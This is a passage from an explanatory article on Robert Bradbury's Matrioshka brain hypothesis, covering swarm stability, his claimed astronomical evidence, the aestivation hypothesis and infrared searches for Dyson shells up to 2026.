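Bradbury's answer fails if the machines wear out quickly, because the stars would come back into view. Lacki's work tests this, though mainly for swarms that nobody steers any longer. In a swarm with randomly tilted orbits, the time before a typical machine hits another is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a complete shell at 1 AU from a star like the Sun, Lacki's more exact figure is about two months. The swarm as a whole would break up sooner, in a cascade lasting only days, because each collision can throw out hundreds of fast fragments that destroy more machines and make more fragments.

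Orderly orbits reduce the risk of collisions, but only up to a point. Circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, so each ring of machines needs a slightly different distance from the star to avoid crossings. Lacki's safest layout tilts each ring a little more than the one inside it. A dense shell would probably have too many rings to fit without overlapping, so its machines would have to pass through gaps between the machines in other rings.

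Gravity would then disturb the swarm's orbits. Jupiter and Saturn would destabilize a swarm around the Sun within a few million years at most, and a close companion star could do it in millennia. Bradbury's builders would remove part of this danger by taking the planets apart, although ejecting Jupiter would require decades of the Sun's energy output. The swarm's own gravity would also wreck a heavy shell of habitats within thousands of years, but a shell of the thinnest material that sunlight would not blow away could withstand it for about nine billion years. Passing stars are harder to avoid, and Lacki finds that they could cause collisions in a large, dense swarm within millions of years even if its star had no planets.

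A working Matrioshka brain can correct its orbits, so these limits do not apply to it. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) quotes Lacki's suggestion that self-copying machines might gather the wreckage and build replacements from it, though probably with some losses. Near-immortality is therefore possible, but only with constant upkeep. Near the star, a lapse of a few months could be fatal, while a 30 K layer around the Sun would take some two thousand years to complete an orbit, which leaves far more time for repairs. Ćirković's comparison of Dyson shells to the pyramids fails because a shell without upkeep would not long outlast its builders.

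### The puzzles Bradbury took for evidence

In the manuscript Bradbury also listed observations that astronomers of the 1990s had trouble explaining, and suggested that Matrioshka brains might be responsible. The most important concerned dark matter, and he reminded Hanson that 90% of the Galaxy's mass was "missing". In January 2000, after reading that the halos of galaxies reach 1.5 million light years from their centres, Bradbury wrote that there must be "lots and lots and lots of MBrains" or else a strange universe with "magic matter".

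Microlensing seemed to offer direct support. The MACHO project watched stars in the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies, and recorded more brightenings than known stars seemed able to cause. The team inferred a large population of dark objects in the halo, the bodies of 0.3 to 0.5 solar masses that Bradbury cited. According to Physics World's *controversy reigns over dark matter claim*, the MACHO team thought such objects could make up half of the dark matter, others got 20% from the same data, and estimates ranged from 0 to 100%. In October 1999 Hanson sent Bradbury a report that astronomers might have seen some of these objects, adding that it should "warm Robert Bradbury's heart". Bradbury asked for their colours and spectra to find out whether they were just white dwarfs, the cooling remains of ordinary stars.

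The evidence for a large population did not last. In 2000, four years before Bradbury last changed the manuscript, the rival EROS team reported in *Not enough stellar Mass Machos in the Galactic Halo* that objects lighter than the Sun could not be an important part of the halo. The mass range that interested him remained controversial for longer, according to *Microlensing as a probe of the Galactic structure* (2010), partly because stars inside the Magellanic Clouds can magnify one another. *Review of results from the EROS microlensing search for massive compact objects* (Moniez, 2009) reported hundreds of candidate events in the plane of the Galaxy but only one among the bright Magellanic stars.

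The longest survey, OGLE, followed nearly 79 million stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud for almost 20 years and recorded thirteen events. Ordinary stars, brown dwarfs and stellar remnants can explain all of them, according to *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo* (2024). OGLE's results for the Small Magellanic Cloud, in *Microlensing optical depth, event rate, and limits on compact objects* (2025), limit objects of one solar mass to 2.9% of the Galaxy's dark matter. If that dark matter totals about a trillion solar masses, Bradbury's 400 billion objects would make up between a tenth and a fifth of it.

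These limits assume that the lens is small. A lens in the halo with half the Sun's mass bends a Magellanic star's light around itself at a distance of at most about 7 AU. A 50 K shell around a star of that mass would have a radius of about 12 AU, so it would block that light, and the background star would disappear for months instead of brightening. Complete shells at the temperature Bradbury later favoured therefore cannot have caused the recorded brightenings, and the OGLE limits do not strictly exclude such shells. But 400 billion of them would make Magellanic stars vanish about as often as smaller objects of the same mass would make them brighten.

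The microwave background provides a more general argument. Its pattern of warm and cool patches formed before there were any stars or civilizations, and it depends on how much ordinary matter the universe contained at the time. In 2003, measurements by the WMAP satellite put this at about a sixth of all matter. Engineers can hide atoms inside a shell, but most of the dark matter never consisted of atoms, so "magic matter" was the better guess of Bradbury's two possibilities.

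A list member raised another objection in July 2000. High-energy gamma rays are lost when they collide with infrared photons in space, so observations of the gamma rays that reach us suggest that there is little infrared light, and hence few Matrioshka brains. Bradbury replied that the rays might not interact with the lower-energy photons from shells colder than liquid nitrogen. That is a fair point about gamma rays, but he could answer almost any failed search by assuming colder shells. The COBE satellite had found an excess of far-infrared light, which he included in his list. Astronomers using later telescopes traced most of it to distant, dusty galaxies.

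Two other items on the list were related. Some globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars, seemed older than the universe, and distant supernovae looked too dim. Astronomers concluded from the supernovae that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes the universe older than many of them had thought. Better distance measurements also lowered the estimated ages of the clusters. Both revisions had begun before Bradbury started the manuscript in 1999. If a steady build-up of shells had been dimming the supernovae, the effect should have kept growing with distance, but by 2004 Hubble telescope observations had shown that it does not.

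The remaining two puzzles were weaker. The galaxy NGC 5907 had a faint halo of light with too few bright stars in it. Later images showed loops of stars around the galaxy, left over from a smaller galaxy it had torn apart, and these loops account for at least some of the light. Bradbury also noted that the cool sources in the IRAS survey are unevenly spread, but natural dust is unevenly spread too.

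### Moving to the cold edge

Bradbury later gave a different answer. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, the preprint of their *New Astronomy* article, Ćirković and Bradbury (2005) proposed that advanced civilizations migrate to the outskirts of the Galaxy. They took their view of these civilizations' motives from the historian Steven Dick, whose "Intelligence Principle" holds that the drive to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution. Dick expected machines to become the predominant form of intelligence. Such "postbiological" civilizations might not inherit their ancestors' urge to expand.

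The outer Galaxy has less starlight to warm a computer. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are also rarer there, and Ćirković and Bradbury considered the danger from them very small beyond 15,000 parsecs from the centre, almost twice the Sun's distance. Matter becomes scarce farther out, so they expected civilizations to settle in a ring. They compared these civilizations to city-states, which have been far more common in human history than empires. Such a compact civilization would waste no energy on broadcasts and might leave younger ones alone for the sake of variety. If so, astronomers who search for radio signals around nearby stars are looking in the wrong places, and nobody is sending the signals they hope to find.

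Bradbury's claim had now narrowed from "almost everywhere we look" to a ring around the edge of the Galaxy. Stars there contain fewer heavy elements, but Ćirković and Bradbury counted this as an advantage, because unburnt hydrogen is fuel and an advanced civilization could make heavier elements from it by controlled fusion. If that is right, it undermines the reply to Hanson, since a shortage of metal is then a poor explanation for all the stars that still shine.

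The benefit of the cold is also small. By the article's figures for starlight and the microwave background, a black object in the Sun's part of the Galaxy but far from any star would be at about 3.5 K. Outside the Galaxy it would be at 2.7 K and could do just over a quarter more computing per joule. A Matrioshka brain is heated by its own star, so one at 50 K would gain almost nothing by moving. Lacki's work provides a better reason to search the outskirts. Stars pass one another less often there, and stars with little metal are less likely to have giant planets, so swarms should last longer.

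Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that conventional radio searches would keep finding nothing, but an empty galaxy would produce the same result. Their stronger test was to look for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, but those edges are faint and hard to observe.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

Ćirković later helped develop a version of the idea in which civilizations wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that early civilizations spread across large regions and then aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. In about 1.4 trillion years the microwave background will have cooled to a minimum near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so a joule could then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. Converting the Earth's mass into energy then would allow more computing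 than burning the whole observable universe now.

This answers Hanson's question about starlight better than Bradbury did. A star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilization that plans to convert the mass itself into energy loses little by letting it shine. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single unusual civilization, or a group within one, could undermine the explanation. They suggest that the sleepers would leave machines on guard, perhaps to stop anyone from launching self-copying probes. The sleepers would also have reason to use the machines to prevent permanent losses, such as the collapse of heavy stars into black holes, so astronomers should see fewer of these than would occur naturally.

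Hanson returned to the argument with two physicists in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019), which showed that waiting is unnecessary. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer's memory and into something else. The aestivation argument assumes that the disorder must go into the microwave background, where the energy required depends on the temperature. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits by putting the disorder into the cold one, until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects were from equilibrium, not on the date. Because the civilization keeps the disorder in matter it controls, it loses nothing it could have used later.

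Waiting helps a civilization only after it has taken over all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues add that even cold, inert matter would be useful, since a civilization could build containers from it to trap background radiation and hold disorder. By this reasoning a Matrioshka brain is wasteful too, because it sends its disorder into open space. A civilization that cared about the far future would have good reason to expand early and take as much matter as it could, which makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain.

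### If there are no Matrioshka brains

Bradbury also asked what stops intelligent life from building Matrioshka brains, if none exist. Known physics does not obviously rule them out. Life or intelligence might be extremely rare, or civilizations might destroy themselves first. Ćirković and Bradbury found both explanations unsatisfactory, the first because it makes the Earth special and the second because every civilization would have to destroy itself. Their own answer has a similar difficulty, since almost every civilization would have to choose to stay compact and quiet. Another possibility is that no civilization can steer a swarm for millions of years without a serious mistake.

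In August 1999 Bradbury wrote that he would be disappointed to live in an uninhabited galaxy. His consolation was that all its matter and energy would be "ours for the taking", though humans would have to solve the hardest problems in physics alone.

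## What infrared searches have found

As of 2026, no infrared search had found a Dyson shell. How far this counts against Bradbury's ideas depends on whether each search could have detected complete shells and cold ones.

### Complete shells

In work published in 2009, Fermilab physicist Richard Carrigan came closest to the infrared-first search Bradbury had asked for. The IRAS satellite had catalogued about 250,000 sources over 96% of the sky and taken rough spectra of the brighter ones at about 8 to 23 microns. Carrigan searched some 11,000 of these spectra for the smooth curve of a blackbody (an ideal absorber whose glow depends only on its temperature) at 100 to 600 K. He could have detected a shell with the Sun's luminosity out to about 300 parsecs, a volume with roughly a million Sun-like stars.

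In 2008 Carrigan reported seventeen candidates, all ambiguous. He singled out four as more interesting than the rest, though still questionable. Wright's review mentions four good candidates, presumably the same ones. Even if all seventeen were shells, there would be only one for every 60,000 or so Sun-like stars in that volume.

Carrigan's result is strong evidence against Bradbury's early, warm stages being common around stars like the Sun. It is much weaker evidence for small stars, because the distance at which the search could detect a shell is proportional to the square root of the star's luminosity. A shell around an M dwarf with a hundredth of the Sun's output would have to lie within about 30 parsecs to be detected. Carrigan also rejected sources that already had a natural explanation, so he would have missed any real shell that someone had misclassified as a dusty star.

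A dusty star is easy to mistake for one surrounded by an artificial shell. A red giant near the end of its life blows off gas, and dust condenses in the gas as it cools. The dust can absorb nearly all the visible light and re-emit it at a few hundred kelvin, just as a shell would. Very young stars can look similar while they are still wrapped in the clouds they formed from. Astronomers can often tell dust from a shell with a good spectrum, since silicate dust has strong features near 10 and 18 microns, while solid panels should have a smooth spectrum.

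Knowing the distance would help even more, because a dusty giant 5,000 times as luminous as the Sun looks as bright from 10,000 parsecs as a shell with the Sun's luminosity does from 140. The European satellite Gaia has measured distances to more than a billion stars, but it works in visible light, so it cannot measure the distance to a source that emits none.

### Partial shells around visible stars

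Jugaku and Nishimura checked 384 visible stars for an infrared excess. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, could check millions by combining data from Gaia and WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues used these data to set upper limits on how common partial shells are out to 5,000 parsecs. According to Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, those limits were weak except for shells that cover most of the star. Young stars surrounded by dust were among the worst contaminants.

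In 2024 Suazo and colleagues searched for individual candidates among about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs that had measurements from Gaia, WISE and the near-infrared survey 2MASS. They compared each star's brightness in these surveys with models of a normal star inside a partial shell at 100 to 700 K. They then removed stars that showed signs of youth, had weak detections or lay in confused parts of the sky. The seven that remained, labelled A to G, were all M dwarfs 143 to 275 parsecs away. In the best-fitting models, the shells had temperatures of 100 to 275 K and gave off 7 to 17% as much power as their stars.

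In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the stars themselves were unusual. They added three similar stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. All ten stars had the masses, sizes and temperatures of ordinary M dwarfs. The team also took spectra of five of them. Hydrogen gas falling onto a young star from a surrounding disc glows strongly, but four of the five showed no such glow, and the fifth glowed only as much as an ordinary active M dwarf.

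Colliding planets or moons might have produced the dust instead. Astronomers know of "extreme debris discs" that turn more than 1% of a star's light into infrared, but nearly all of them surround larger stars. The few known around M dwarfs do show the hydrogen glow. If dust near these stars produced the infrared, it was a type nobody had seen before.

### The galaxies behind the candidates

A third possibility was that the infrared light came from a galaxy behind the star. WISE blurs a point of light into a spot about 6 arcseconds wide at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds wide at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so a galaxy that appears a few arcseconds from a star merges with it in the image. Some galaxies, called hot dust-obscured galaxies, contain a giant black hole that is swallowing gas behind thick dust, which makes them bright at 12 and 22 microns and very faint at shorter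 wavelengths. When an M dwarf lies in front of one, the two together look like a star with a partial shell.

In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to A, B and G. This was suspicious because only about 0.5% of M dwarfs in one survey gave off steady, detectable radio waves. A year later they observed G with networks of linked radio telescopes and found that the source was more than 5 arcseconds from the star. It was so intense that it had to be gas around a giant black hole in a distant galaxy. They detected no radio emission from the star itself.

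In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues used existing data to test the other nine candidates. If a galaxy supplies the long-wavelength light, the centre of the WISE image should be offset from the star's Gaia position. They corrected for each star's motion across the sky, compared the offsets with those of 155 ordinary M dwarfs, and searched deeper images for faint neighbours.

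The evidence of contamination was strongest for B and C. At 12 microns, the centre of B's image was 2.8 arcseconds from the star but 0.5 from the radio source. C's was 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint object listed in a survey catalogue as having a 90% chance of being a galaxy. For A, the radio source almost coincided with the star, but the WISE images at 3.4 and 4.6 microns were displaced far more than those of comparable stars. The results for E, F, H and J were ambiguous, and D and I showed no clear sign of contamination.

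Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues then found a galaxy behind D anyway, using James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E from July and September 2025. Webb is sharp enough to separate the stars from galaxies this close to them on the sky, and each star has one about 1 arcsecond away. At 5.6 microns the stars supply about 80% of the combined light, but at 15 microns D supplies about 2% and E about 10%. The expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxies' light, giving redshifts of about 0.92 for D's galaxy and 0.41 for E's, so they lie billions of light years behind the stars. D's galaxy resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy, while E's looks more like a dusty galaxy forming stars rapidly. A shell or debris disc at the temperature Suazo and colleagues had inferred would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for Webb to show as a separate object.

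Three of the original seven candidates, D, E and G, are therefore explained by a confirmed galaxy. B and C very probably are too, and A probably is. Only F has no identified contaminant. Of the three additions, H and J have faint neighbours that might contribute, and I has none. As of the July 2026 papers, four of the original seven, or seven of all ten, still lack a confirmed explanation. But D showed no significant displacement in the archival test even though a galaxy explains it, so the lack of evidence against F and I means little. Korn and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten. The Webb programme also includes A, but not F or I.

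Suazo and colleagues had considered such galaxies but expected only two or three cases. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000 and applied it to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that the calculation should have started from all 5 million stars, since some may have passed the detection threshold only because a galaxy behind them added its light. That gives about 60 cases, which is an overestimate because other steps in the selection would have removed most of those galaxies.

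It is less certain that hot dust-obscured galaxies can account for every candidate. Seven chance alignments would require about 0.5 of these galaxies per square degree, about 16 times the measured density of brighter ones. Most of the candidates are fainter than those, and faint galaxies are more common. Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that there are enough faint ones to produce the seven alignments. As E shows, other kinds of dusty galaxy can also produce the effect.

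Even if all seven candidates had been real, they would have amounted to one star in 700,000. Such shells could be more common than that, because the selection would have discarded some real ones, including any around stars too faint for WISE to detect at the longer wavelengths. Still, warm partial shells that capture a tenth or more of a star's light must be very rare nearby. This fits Bradbury's expectation that there would be few half-built shells.

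### Whole galaxies

If shells enclosed a large share of a galaxy's stars, the galaxy would be fainter than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in the infrared. Astronomers could notice this without seeing individual stars, so a search of galaxies can look for complete shells as well as partial ones.

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues, including Wright, published a search of about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data for unusually red infrared colours. None of the galaxies could be converting more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared waste heat, and only 50 were bright enough to be converting more than half. Those 50 were not good candidates, since dusty galaxies with many young stars have the same colours. The search could rule out a galaxy whose inhabitants had enclosed almost all its stars, but not one where they used a third of the starlight.

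Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, reported much lower limits of 1.7 to 2.9% for about 20,000 galaxies, assuming waste heat at 150 to 600 K. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, objected that these are not measurements of any particular galaxy. Huang and colleagues divided a typical upper limit on the infrared power by the Milky Way's luminosity. They also left out galaxies with the colours of rapid star formation or an active black hole, where waste heat would be hardest to recognize.

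Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies, but modelled each one's stars, gas, dust and central black hole. They used brightness measurements in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to 24 microns. Their method relies on the conservation of energy. If shells intercept a fraction α of the starlight and radiate at temperature T, the light at frequency ν changes from Lν to

(1 − α)Lν + α L πBν(T) / σT⁴

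where L is the total starlight and Bν(T) is the blackbody spectrum. The first term is the starlight that escapes, and the second is the waste heat. Dust also turns starlight into infrared, but it dims blue light more than red. Opaque shells dim all colours equally. The visible and ultraviolet measurements therefore indicate how much infrared the dust should produce, and any surplus needs another explanation.

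To test the sensitivity of this search, Curtis and colleagues added artificial waste heat at 300 K to the data for every galaxy, with α between 0 and 50%. They detected it in half of the elliptical galaxies once α reached 4 or 5%. In spiral galaxies, which contain more dust, α had to reach about 20%. In the real data, no galaxy was fitted better by a model with shells than by one without. For 29 ellipticals and similar galaxies with no dominant active black hole, the median upper limit on α was 0.3%. From the whole sample, they concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have shells absorbing a quarter of the starlight. For shells absorbing 5%, the limit is 14.6%, so the data are compatible with one galaxy in ten having them.

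Active black holes remain the main source of confusion. The model initially assigned 18% of the starlight in the galaxy M77 to shells, although M77 has a well-known black hole surrounded by warm dust. When Curtis and colleagues cut out the centre, the figure fell to 10%, which they attribute to light leaking past the cut. For the few galaxies like M77, α could be as high as 50 to 70%.

In 2016, Lacki searched the Planck satellite's catalogue of compact sources for the spectrum of a galaxy hidden behind an opaque screen that radiates just above the temperature of the microwave background. He found no such source. The search covered about three million galaxies and would have revealed a galaxy like the Milky Way hidden in this way out to 700 million parsecs. Lacki concluded that Type III civilizations effectively do not exist in the observable universe. That goes beyond his evidence, since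 he could exclude only galaxies that were completely hidden and extremely cold.

All these limits apply to a share of the light, which can differ greatly from the share of stars enclosed. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, while a civilization that wants a lasting supply of energy might prefer the small ones. Curtis and colleagues estimate that a thousand stars in the Sun's neighbourhood emit about 500 times the Sun's power, including about 25 times from Sirius alone. Roughly 750 of those stars would be M dwarfs, each emitting about a hundredth of the Sun's power, so together they would supply less than 2% of the light. A civilization could therefore enclose three quarters of the stars in a spiral galaxy like ours and still capture far less than the 20% of the light that Curtis and colleagues typically need for a detection.

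Bradbury's civilizations would be especially hard to find this way because they do not spread to other stars. A civilization spreading at even a thousandth of the speed of light would cross a galaxy in about 100 million years, so if civilizations did spread, nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully occupied. Civilizations that arise separately and never spread could leave a galaxy with only some of its stars enclosed for billions of years.

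### How cold a shell could hide

The searches compare with Bradbury's later prediction of complete shells at about 50 K as follows:

| Search | Must the star be visible? | Radiator temperatures | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrigan, IRAS spectra | No | 100–600 K | 300 parsecs for the Sun's luminosity | Four questionable candidates |
| Project Hephaistos, 2024 | Yes | 100–700 K | 300 parsecs | Seven candidates, at least three of them background galaxies |
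| Griffith, WISE galaxies | No | About 100–600 K | About 100,000 galaxies | No galaxy above 85% of starlight |
| Huang, WISE galaxies | No | 150–600 K | About 20,000 nearby galaxies | Limits of 1.7–2.9%, disputed |
| Curtis, galaxy models | No, but some of the galaxy's starlight must escape | Above 100 K | 129 nearby galaxies | No detection |
| Lacki, Planck galaxies | No | Just above 2.7 K | 700 million parsecs for a galaxy like ours | No detection |

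Nearly all the searches go no colder than about 100 K because of the wavelengths they used. At 22 microns, the longest WISE wavelength, a 100 K shell is about as bright as a 300 K shell of the same luminosity. A 50 K shell is nearly 50 times fainter, and a 30 K shell nearly 40,000 times fainter. Shells below about 25 K emit outside every band that Curtis and colleagues used in their models, so a galaxy with many such shells would look exactly like a smaller galaxy with none.

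Cold shells would still show up at longer wavelengths, and the IRAS catalogue has too few sources for the boldest version of Bradbury's claim to be true. IRAS also observed at 60 and 100 microns, where it should have detected any complete shell with the Sun's luminosity and a temperature between about 20 and 100 K, out to at least 300 parsecs. If these shells were as common as visible Sun-like stars, the catalogue would contain about a million of them. It has only 250,000 entries, and most are ordinary stars, galaxies and clouds.

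The Planck catalogue gives a tighter limit for shells at 10 K. There are tens of millions of Sun-like stars within 2500 parsecs, Garrett's estimate of Planck's reach, but Planck listed only tens of thousands of compact sources over the whole sky. Even if every source were a shell, fewer than one in a few hundred of those stars could be hidden.

The count does not rule out shells around faint stars. IRAS could have detected a 50 K shell around an M dwarf with a hundredth of the Sun's output only within about 85 parsecs. That volume contains fewer than 200,000 M dwarfs, and the catalogue lists enough sources to include an equal number hidden inside shells. Astronomers would have to identify the individual sources to rule them out, and nobody has yet done this for cold shells.
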